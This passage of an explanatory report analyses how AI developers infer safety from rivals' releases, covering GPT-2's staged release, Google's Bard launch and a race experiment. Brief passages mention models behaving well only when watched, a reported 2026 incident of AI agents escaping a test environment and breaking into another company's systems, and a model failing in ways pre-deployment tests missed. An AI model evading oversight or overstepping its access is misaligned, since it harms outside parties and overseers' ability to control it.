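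But all five developers can work this out. If they all hold back regardless of their results, a rival's restraint no longer reveals anything about its tests. A developer with a favourable result should then trust that result and release, which brings the argument back to where it started.

The solution is for each developer to release only some of the time after a favourable result. Call this probability *x*. A rival stays silent with probability 1 − 0.7*x* if the step is safe and 1 − 0.3*x* if it is dangerous. The developers have no reason to change their behaviour when four silences exactly cancel one favourable result:

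7/3 × [(1 − 0.7*x*) / (1 − 0.3*x*)]⁴ = 1

This gives an *x* of about 0.42. The post works out a larger case with 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time. In that case, each person with a favourable impression should act with a probability of about 15%.

With five developers, this strategy does better than having everyone act on their own result, but it is still not very good.

| How the five developers decide | Dangerous step taken | Safe step missed |
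|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own result | 83% | 0.2% |
| Each acts on a favourable result 42% of the time | 49% | 18% |
| One developer decides for everyone | 30% | 30% |
| Majority vote | 16% | 16% |

If taking a dangerous step is as bad as missing a safe one, five rational developers that cannot communicate do slightly worse than one developer deciding alone. A very large number of such developers would together take 47% of dangerous steps and miss 23% of safe ones. If taking a dangerous step is one and a half times as bad as missing a safe one, rational developers release less often, and five of them would take 31% of dangerous steps and miss 39% of safe ones. The post calls rational unilateralists "still rather lousy" and recommends that they vote.

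Releasing at random would be an odd policy for a company, but test results come in degrees, so a developer can raise its standard for release instead. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher the standard should be in a version of their model where the true value of an action and the error in each estimate vary by similar amounts. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1, which is as large as a typical error. They doubt that people can usually do such calculations in practice, because benefits and harms are hard to put on a single scale.

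So the reply is right that the curse depends on how actors reason, but correcting for it removes only part of the problem. The correction also applies mainly to developers that decide without seeing what the others do. Once a release is public, a follower can take into account what its rivals actually did.

To do that, it needs some idea of how its rivals make decisions. Suppose they follow the rational strategy and release only 42% of the time after a favourable result. The first mover's release still has a ratio of 7/3, because nobody releases after an unfavourable result. But a rival that doesn't release may well have had a favourable result too, so each decision not to release has a ratio of 0.81 instead of 0.43. After one release and three decisions not to release, the follower should put the chance that the model is safe at 35%, compared with 7% if its rivals simply act on their results.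 Rivals' decisions not to release are weaker evidence of danger when they hold back out of caution about the curse.

### How people decide when one is enough

The evidence on whether people make this correction is mixed. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six played a game modelled on a jury. When a conviction had to be unanimous, many players voted to convict even though their private information pointed to innocence. This was much as the theory predicts, but the theory was less accurate about the groups' decisions. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites this experiment in support, along with a 2003 study by Hendricks and co-authors, which found that firms bidding in US federal auctions largely avoided overpaying. That result is encouraging for AI developers, though bidders get to learn from many auctions.

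In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) got a less encouraging result from a voting experiment designed to find out where people go wrong. Between 50% and 80% of players chose badly, depending on the feedback they received. Players mainly struggled to learn from events that had not happened, such as all the other votes going a certain way. In the 2012 working paper, they reported that the mistake persisted when players gained experience and even when players received hints.

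People find it easier to learn from choices they can see. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared juries that voted all at once with juries that voted in turn. The odd incentives that Feddersen and Pesendorfer found should in theory exist in both, but people behaved quite differently in the two versions. They used what they could infer from earlier votes, but did not reliably work out what it would mean for their own vote to be decisive. Followers should therefore learn more easily from a public release than first movers do from imagining why everyone else is holding back. Followers still need some imagination to take account of silent refusals, so they probably give them too little weight.

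In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) studied the unilateralist's choice directly, in eight experiments with 1,518 people and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges considered scenarios in which any one person could make a risky event happen, and members of the public played games with the same structure. Everyone had the same goal but different information. Lewis and colleagues were interested in real cases such as the horsepox genome, which a single team could publish even if other researchers would have held back for fear of misuse.

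People often acted when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from taking a step that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. The fear of responsibility reduced this problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

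Baldava describes one of the games in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the fifth experiment. A prize was in box A or box B, with equal probability. Each player received a private clue pointing to one of the boxes and the probability that the clue was right, which ranged from 51% to 100%. The group opened box A unless at least one player chose box B. A player therefore had to decide how reliable a clue pointing to B should be before acting on it.

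Baldava fitted simple formulas to the results. These suggest that in groups of three playing for one cent, people acted on average once a clue was about 76% reliable, close to the best threshold of about 75%. When the prize was a dollar, they waited for about 80%, which is more cautious than necessary. In groups of 40, their thresholds were only about one percentage point higher than in groups of three, while the best threshold rose to about 96%. If all 40 players acted at 77%, the group would wrongly open box B about nine times in ten when the prize was in A, compared with about one time in twenty at 96%.

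By this measure, five developers that knew the stakes were high might be close to the right level of caution. The best threshold for a group of five is about 83%, and people playing for a dollar would use about 80%. But these players chose without seeing what the others had done. Once a rival has released a model, nobody can hold the follower solely responsible for the consequences, so the fear that restrained some players would probably restrain a follower less.

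## GPT-2 in 2019: replication, and no visible harm as a reason to release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs, but released only a small version. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the released version had 124 million. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, according to its report on the decision, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

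In the meantime, several other groups built similar models and had to decide whether to publish them while OpenAI held back.

### Who copied GPT-2, and who published

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it knew of no public release of a model as large as the full version. Some developers copied its restraint. The software company Hugging Face decided not to release a large model based on GPT-2. AI21 Labs, a startup, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and noted that other public models were already that size. Matching those models kept AI21's release small, but a company that takes the largest public model as its limit can release a larger one whenever another developer does.

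Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study how to detect such text. At first they gave the largest version only to other researchers. They later released it to everyone, explaining that several months had passed and other large models were public, so they saw "little harm" in it.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. He spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on it, on top of free computing from Google, according to his account of the project, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. In June he announced that he would publish the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He talked to OpenAI's staff for an hour and still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence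 Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, persuaded him that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2 did, because somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. Leahy kept his copy private. He gave up little by doing so, because it performed significantly worse than OpenAI's model, as he admitted in an *Addendum*.

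Later in August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy, becoming the first to release a model of that size. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues justified the release by arguing that many other people could do the same, since "our replication efforts are not unique", and that large models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Their work had taken less time because they could adapt the code another group had published for Grover.

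The first reason, that others could build the model too, is weaker than it sounds. Gokaslan and colleagues valued the computing at about $50,000. Google had provided it free, as it had for Leahy, but a spammer could not count on that. Leahy's disappointing copy also suggests that replication was harder than two successful students might think. Once the Brown model was online, spammers no longer needed the money or skill to build their own, so its release helped them more than the first reason implies.

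The students had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, without success. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI, in turn, was largely unable to find out how other groups' replications were going. Leahy got his conversation after publicly announcing a deadline. It is impossible to know whether a similar talk would have changed the Brown group's mind.

### OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full model

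When OpenAI released its largest GPT-2 model in November, it was following other developers. A copy of the model had been available for more than two months, and others had released larger models. OpenAI's announcement mentioned the larger models but did not give them as its reason for the release. It said it was keeping to its original plan so that other developers would have a complete example of a staged release to learn from.

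Solaiman and colleagues do use a version of "others have it" in the accompanying report. They argue that secrecy stopped working once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, because "motivated actors can still replicate results". Like other "already out there" reasoning, this argument is not evidence that GPT-2 was safe.

OpenAI also compared the full model with the 774-million-parameter model it had released in August. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of machine-written news out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain over the August model made it more inclined to release the full one. But Solaiman and colleagues note that the full model's advantage was mainly in its best outputs rather than its average ones. A propagandist who generated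 20 articles and published the best one would benefit more from the full model than the average scores suggest.

The remaining reason was that OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Unlike the replication argument, this reason bears on whether the model is dangerous, and its strength depends on where OpenAI had looked. Its staff had monitored online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, which had died down by May, but no sign that anyone had written code to do it. The people discussing it seemed to have little technical skill.

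Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into amateurs, people with moderate programming skills, and well-funded groups such as those that work for governments. They acknowledged that the well-funded groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model. It also knew misuse was possible, because a partner at the Middlebury Institute had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

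### What a quiet period is worth

Let *h* be the chance that a dangerous system would have caused visible harm by now. The chance of seeing no visible harm is 1 if the system is safe and 1 − *h* if it is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio in favor of safety is 1/(1 − *h*).

The table applies this to a developer that initially puts the chance of safety at 50%, and to the follower in the earlier example, which put it at 7% because three rivals had tested the model and declined to release it.

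| Chance that danger would have shown (*h*) | Odds of safety multiplied by | Starting from 50% | Starting from 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 53% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 91% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 89% |

Depending on *h*, the absence of visible harm can be almost worthless or nearly decisive as evidence of safety. That follower needed at least a 60% chance of safety for a release to be worthwhile, so *h* would have to be about 95% for the absence of visible harm alone to change its decision.

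How quickly *h* rises over time depends on how soon a dangerous model would cause visible harm. Suppose such a model has a 10% chance of causing visible harm in any month. The chance that it would have done so within nine months, *h*, is 61%. If no harm appears in that time, a developer that started at even odds should be 72% confident that the model is safe. If the monthly chance is 1%, the developer should be only 52% confident. If the harm takes at least a year to develop, its absence in the first nine months is no evidence that the model is safe.

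Someone also has to notice the harm and trace it to the model. If a dangerous model had an 80% chance of doing harm by now, but observers would recognise only a quarter of such cases, *h* is 0.2 and seeing no harm raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 56%.

A misuse of GPT-2 had just gone largely unnoticed. In the last week of October 2019, days before OpenAI's announcement, a Harvard medical student named Max Weiss used a bot to submit 1,001 machine-written comments to Medicaid.gov, where the US government was seeking public opinion on a change to Idaho's health coverage. He describes the test in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, and Input reported that the text came from GPT-2. According to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019), the fakes made up more than half of the 1,810 comments before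 Weiss withdrew them. The site blocked one of his addresses but accepted comments from the others. When he asked 108 people to tell the fakes from real comments, they were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. This was a researcher's experiment and did no lasting damage, but someone with worse intentions could have done the same, and OpenAI would probably not have learned of it by watching forums.

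For GPT-2, *h* was different for each kind of attacker. Suppose OpenAI had started with a 50% chance that the model was safe, a 25% chance that it was dangerous in the hands of amateurs and a 25% chance that it was dangerous only in the hands of governments. Suppose also that misuse by amateurs would have had an 80% chance of being noticed by November, and misuse by governments a 10% chance. After the months without visible misuse, the chance that the model is safe rises to 65% and the chance of danger from amateurs falls to 6%. The chance of danger from governments rises from 25% to 29%, because their misuse would probably have gone unnoticed. Solaiman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without putting numbers on it. They thought the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than they had feared, but they did not rule out other threats.

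The lack of visible harm was also mostly evidence about smaller versions of the model. The public had used the smallest version for nine months, the next for six and the 774-million-parameter version for less than three. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models grew more reliable and coherent, so harmless use of a small model was weaker evidence about a large one. The best evidence about the full size came from the Brown students' copy, which had been public since August with no known abuse. A careful follower therefore has a reason to wait and watch after a first release, because it can learn something from the aftermath even when the release reveals little about what the first mover's tests found.

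### Harms that take longer, or hide

If GPT-2 had been good at producing spam that fooled people, spammers would have had a strong motive to use it at once, and recipients would have complained. A few months without visible harm are therefore fairly good evidence against that kind of harm. They are much weaker evidence against a slow loss of trust in what people read online, because no single incident would reveal it.

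Misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, can be harder still to observe. A misaligned model may behave well in every situation that its users and testers have tried so far, and a model that can tell when people are watching may behave well for that reason. Many months of good behaviour could then leave *h* close to zero. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure, which the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. The clean results on the earlier tests had been weak evidence because the model had not had time to go wrong in them, while the longer internal use had a higher *h*.

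Developers may also watch for the wrong harms. After two years of offering its later models through an API, OpenAI found that misuse often differed from the forms it had feared most. A developer that watches only for the harm it predicted should not set *h* much higher than its confidence in that prediction.

### Growing used to a warning sign

In the years before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers repeatedly found erosion in the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time, the shuttle came back safely, and managers took this to confirm that the erosion was acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which a practice that breaks a safety rule comes to seem normal because nothing terrible happens. On the night before the launch, engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that launching was unsafe, whereas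 previously someone would have had to prove that it was safe.

Those flights were near misses, and a near miss needs a different calculation from a quiet period. Suppose sound seals erode on 10% of flights and never fail, while badly designed seals erode on 60% of flights, and one in 20 of those eroded flights ends in disaster. If a manager starts at even odds and mistakenly counts only the shuttle's safe return, leaving out the erosion, he will be 51% confident that the seals are sound, when he should be 15% confident.

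Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are open to the same drift. They attribute this to pressure to ship, false assurance from past success, information lost between departments, and overseers who lose their independence. They call it "logically invalid" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. That goes too far, since a quiet period is valid evidence whenever *h* is above zero. But people can easily give it too much weight, particularly when a launch date depends on it.

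Some of the argument has solid support. Official investigations documented the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in detail, and a review of 33 studies found similar drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases from known failures, so the cases cannot show how often such drift ends in disaster. They offer no new measurements of AI companies, and point instead to resignations by safety researchers, revisions of safety frameworks and a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. They accept that the resignations and revisions would also fit organisations that were learning under difficult conditions, and write that "consistency is not proof".

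They propose a test based on when companies change their safety rules. If companies are learning, the rules should change after new safety findings, whereas if they are normalizing risk, the rules should loosen after competitors' moves. When they proposed it, nobody had yet run this test on the full history of companies' policies.

The GPT-2 release fits parts of both accounts. OpenAI based its November decision partly on new research, which looks like learning. But in August it had said it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the smaller model changed its mind. Release was the default, and stopping it required evidence of harm. Barkett and colleagues warn against staged releases like this and would require evidence of safety at every stage. OpenAI's looser rule was probably reasonable for a model as limited as GPT-2, but it would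 be a poor rule for a model whose first visible harm could be a catastrophe.

### Did the delay buy useful time?

Solaiman and colleagues wanted time to study the risks and for other researchers and the public to prepare. No model of GPT-2's full size was public for about six months, until the Brown students published theirs. During the nine-month staged release, OpenAI arranged for four research organisations to study GPT-2 and released a tool that detected the full model's text with about 95% accuracy.

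That detector was a weak defence. If it was wrong about 5% of human writing, a website that checked a million human-written posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. So the delay produced knowledge about the risks and some practice in sharing a model with outside researchers, but little that would have stopped a determined spammer.

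Withholding GPT-2 may also have encouraged copying. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they set out to replicate the model because OpenAI had not released it. Jack Clark, who had worked on the release at OpenAI, came to suspect that there would have been fewer copies if the company had simply published GPT-2, since some people built theirs to prove OpenAI wrong. The text collection behind OpenGPT-2, Gokaslan and colleagues' replication, also had uses beyond GPT-2. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that people were still downloading the collection close to 500,000 times a month.

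Opinion split at once. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative, with some saying the model was nothing special and OpenAI only wanted attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that GPT-2 was a substantial improvement at writing long passages. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some AI researchers had called the February decision a smart precaution, while others had dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

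Later writers often viewed staged release more favorably than the forecast of harm behind it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that outside auditors examine models during a staged release, and that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Zellers (2019), in *Why We Released Grover*, had already suggested letting reviewers vote on whether a risky model should become public. Either idea would give the most optimistic developer less control over the decision, but only if that developer agreed to take part. Staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the image generator Stable Diffusion began with hosted access in 2022, and that its weights leaked 12 days later.

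Clark concluded in 2024 that OpenAI had foreseen the right kinds of misuse but had expected them too soon. Most of them arrived with much better and easier-to-use systems. Willison (2024) pointed out in *GPT-2 five years later* that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. Withholding GPT-2 could therefore only have delayed access to such a model.

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI later wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it used to expect advanced AI to arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led policy research at the company, rejected this account. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage said none of the caution rested on that belief, and that he worried OpenAI was setting up a rule requiring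 "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone could act.

Brundage's argument is more convincing. GPT-2 turned out to be mostly harmless, which is evidence about GPT-2 and some evidence that OpenAI's staff overestimated how quickly misuse would follow. It doesn't show that they were wrong to wait, because they could not yet tell whether the model was harmless, and waiting only meant that researchers went without a fairly weak model for nine months. A company that treats the outcome as proof that the caution was unnecessary will be less cautious with its next model, whatever that model can do.

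## Google's releases after ChatGPT, and an experiment on falling behind

OpenAI became a first mover again in November 2022, when it opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. Google had mostly kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, inside the company. Less than four months later, it released Bard, which was built on LaMDA, although some of its own reviewers had advised against the release. Journalists obtained slides, recordings and messages from those months, so outsiders know more about Google's reasons than about most other followers' reasons.

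### Why Google had held back

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. In 2022, Google released a public version of LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out prototypes, but few people could use it. Fortune (2023) contrasted Google's caution about who could use its models with OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT.

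At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity by holding back LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that executives feared a hasty release would damage the brand. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) quotes James Manyika, the executive responsible for technology and society, on the technology's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges".

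These executives worried that a chatbot could harm people, for instance by giving them dangerous advice, and that it could embarrass the company. A rival's success can ease the worry about embarrassment within weeks, even if the advice is still just as dangerous.

### From "code red" to Bard

In December, Google's management declared a "code red" and moved staff and resources to AI. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later said he had not issued the code red himself. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the executives on the company's Advanced Technology Review Council and told them Pichai was pushing hard for releases. Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation group, described the meeting to her staff in a recording that The New York Times reviewed. In her summary, Walker said "This is the company priority", asked for concerns, and then said "Let's get in line." Some executives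 replied that they would maintain safety standards.

Gennai told her group that month that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products' readiness for release in several categories, and child safety still required a score of 100%. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. This account comes from Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which republished a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees.

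By January, Google was planning to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, according to slides described in a New York Times report that Deccan Herald reprinted. Accuracy and safety were priorities for the search demonstration. Google set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output rather than prevent it. The New York Times also reported that Google planned to create a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

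Google announced Bard in February and opened it to "trusted testers" first, Peers noted in *What Google's AI Catch-Up Reveals*. An employee told Fortune (2023) that Google had accelerated its AI projects and was "trying to respond super quickly". Another employee wrote in an internal message, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

Google asked employees to try Bard before the wider release. One reported that Bard's instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its scuba advice could cause serious injury or death. Two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the launch. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this, saying that she had added risks to the reviewers' list and that reviewers were not supposed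 to decide whether an experiment went ahead. She also said the decision was not hers alone, because a group of senior leaders had approved a limited launch with guardrails and disclaimers.

Google opened Bard to some users on March 21. It said it released Bard only as a limited experiment because of the internal debates, so the objections may have changed how Google released Bard without stopping it. Pichai said in Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023) that Google had chosen one of its smaller models because it wanted to be sure it could handle a more capable one. The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) quotes him comparing Bard to "a souped-up Civic" racing more powerful cars. According to AIwire (2023), when the television programme *60 Minutes* asked him whether Bard was safe for society, he said he thought so, given that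 Google had launched it "as an experiment in a limited way".

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment."

### What Google learned from ChatGPT

Neither the Bloomberg investigation nor the New York Times investigation quotes anyone at Google arguing that OpenAI must have found chatbots safe. Both relied heavily on worried employees, so they may have missed some of the arguments for release. Insurance Journal reported that some staff did believe that Google had checked Bard thoroughly and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But they based that belief on Google's own checks and a comparison with rivals' products, not on what OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT revealed about safety.

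Pichai came closest to saying that Google inferred something from ChatGPT. He told Hard Fork that Google had perhaps looked more at where such models go wrong, while users also saw their potential, and that their reception of ChatGPT had been a surprise. He did not think OpenAI had been reckless. According to NDTV, he said in October 2025 that ChatGPT's launch had excited him because "I knew the window had shifted". PPC Land reports that he spoke of a shifting window again in a 2026 interview, to describe how fast people were adopting AI.

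So Google did learn something, but mainly from the public's reaction. Millions of people wanted a chatbot and were willing to put up with its mistakes, which bears on the reputational risk Dean had mentioned. Suppose that releasing a chatbot would bring Google 4 units of benefit and 6 of embarrassment, so it holds back. If ChatGPT's reception shows that people tolerate errors, the embarrassment might fall to 2, and the release becomes worthwhile for Google, even though anyone who follows the scuba advice is in as much danger as before.

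OpenAI's decision alone would have been a poor reason to overrule Google's testers. Google was like Bob in the urn game when his blue ball cancels out Ann's guess of red. Microsoft had released a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February, but the chatbot used OpenAI's technology, so its release was hardly a second independent judgment. Google had also been weighing the risks of its own chatbots since at least 2020, so it had little reason to trust OpenAI's evidence over its own.

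ChatGPT's record in use was better evidence than the decision to release it. By spring it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. If it had often led people into immediate physical danger, someone would probably have noticed, so *h*, the chance that a danger would have shown by then, was fairly high for that kind of harm. An executive could reasonably have made this argument, but it would have been much weaker for some harms Gennai's team had listed, such as emotional attachment to a chatbot, which may develop slowly. The record was also evidence about ChatGPT rather than Bard, in which Google's testers had found specific faults.

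Google showed many signs of competitive pressure. ChatGPT looked like the first serious threat in decades to its $149 billion search business, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned for meetings about how to respond. Pichai said Google had been following OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their release had also given Google some information about OpenAI's judgment, yet Google kept LaMDA back. The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect because neither earlier model was a chatbot open to everyone, but the most obvious change in November 2022 was the number of users.

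Microsoft felt the pressure too, although it was OpenAI's partner. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, argued in an internal email in March 2023 that whoever launches first wins in the long run "just because they got started first". He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had decided in the summer of 2022, after seeing OpenAI's newest model, that the technology was ready. ChatGPT came out later that year, so its success may have hurried Microsoft but cannot explain Nadella's decision.

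### Was Google moving anyway?

Google might have released a chatbot at about the same time even without ChatGPT. Dean told staff in December that the company was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products". Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the review council went over products that Google expected to show in May, including an image generator and a third version of AI Test Kitchen. Google must have started at least some of that work before ChatGPT appeared. Some employees had also wanted earlier releases so that public feedback could improve the technology.

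Pichai's later interviews partly support this account. In April 2026, he said that Google had "even conceived the product, which is ChatGPT", in the form of LaMDA. He added that the internal version he saw had been "a lot more toxic" and that Google had perhaps set a higher bar for quality, according to PPC Land. In 2025, he said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and that launching when OpenAI did would have carried a lot of risk.

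Pichai's "a few months" is ambiguous. If he was counting from November 2022, the date falls in early or mid 2023, roughly when Bard came out, and ChatGPT hardly changed the schedule. If he meant a few months after Bard's actual release, ChatGPT brought it forward. Either way, he was recalling events years later and had reason to reject the unflattering stories that Google was slow and that it panicked.

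The most plausible reading is that Google already had a chatbot on the way, and that ChatGPT's popularity made it accept more risk and probably move sooner. If Google had simply been finishing planned work, it would have had no obvious need to recalibrate its acceptable risk or speed up its ethics reviews.

It is also unclear how far safety explains Google's earlier restraint. The hosts of Hard Fork pointed out that a chatbot could undermine Google's search advertising, and that people inside the company blamed bureaucracy for its slowness. When they asked Pichai how much of the delay had been about safety and how much about the product, he said it was "tough to say". If Google would have kept LaMDA back even after reassuring test results, its silence gave developers watching in 2022 only weak evidence that chatbots were dangerous.

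### A race in which both players know the danger

Safety evidence, public opinion and competition all changed at once for Google, so we cannot tell from its history how much each one mattered. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which Fernández Domingos and Han told every player exactly how the risk worked, so nobody had a reason to take a rival's move as evidence of safety and copy it.

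The main analysis covered 338 people recruited online. They competed in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

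From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk, set at 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe.

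These rules make Unsafe development tempting even when the risk is high. The table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race.

| How the two players choose | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

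A player who chooses Unsafe for one round against a Safe rival wins instead of tying, and the gain from winning far outweighs the added risk. At the highest risk, two players who always choose Unsafe earn about an eighth of what they would have earned if both had always chosen Safe. But a player gains nothing by choosing Safe if the rival always chooses Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups.

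The figure was 64% in the 10% group, which Fernández Domingos and Han added later, so a large enough change in risk may matter after all. But the comparison is rough, because the groups took part at different times and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

After finding no support for either hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han explored what else was associated with Unsafe choices. The clearest factor was the opponent's last move. In the full model, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%.

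Position in the race had a less consistent effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But this effect was no longer statistically significant when the model excluded each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to do so again. The paper's title therefore somewhat overstates its results.

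The finding about opponents is better supported, but it also has weaknesses. The registered analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe choices than others, gives a ratio of about 1.3 instead of 1.8, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading these associations as the causal effect of one move on the next, because each move depends on everything before it.

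They then built a simple model of the race in which some players copy their opponent's last move. Two copiers who start Safe stay Safe to the end. If one starts Unsafe, they swap roles every round, so one of them is always taking the risk. Of the model's four strategies, starting Safe and then copying is the only stable one when the risk is 90%. At the two lower risk levels, the stable strategies start Unsafe. In this model, fear of a heavy private loss can prevent the first unsafe move, but a milder risk does not.

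This would be less reassuring for AI, where much of the harm could fall on people outside the company. The game leaves those people out, because only the players can lose anything, and only if they win or tie. That rule may also explain some of the effect of being behind, since a player who is sure to lose can choose Unsafe at no risk. In a nine-round race at the 90% risk, the best reply to a rival who always chooses Unsafe is to choose Unsafe in every round except one, lose the race and keep about 17 points. A developer that was behind would not be exempt from losses in this way if its model hurt people.

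The players were also individuals competing anonymously for a couple of pounds. Companies have customers, lawyers and regulators to consider, which might make them more careful, but they also have far more money at stake, which might make them less careful. The experiment shows that people may match a rival's risky behaviour even when they can learn nothing about the danger from it, but it can't show how strongly Google or any other company would do the same.

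### Telling competitive following from a cascade

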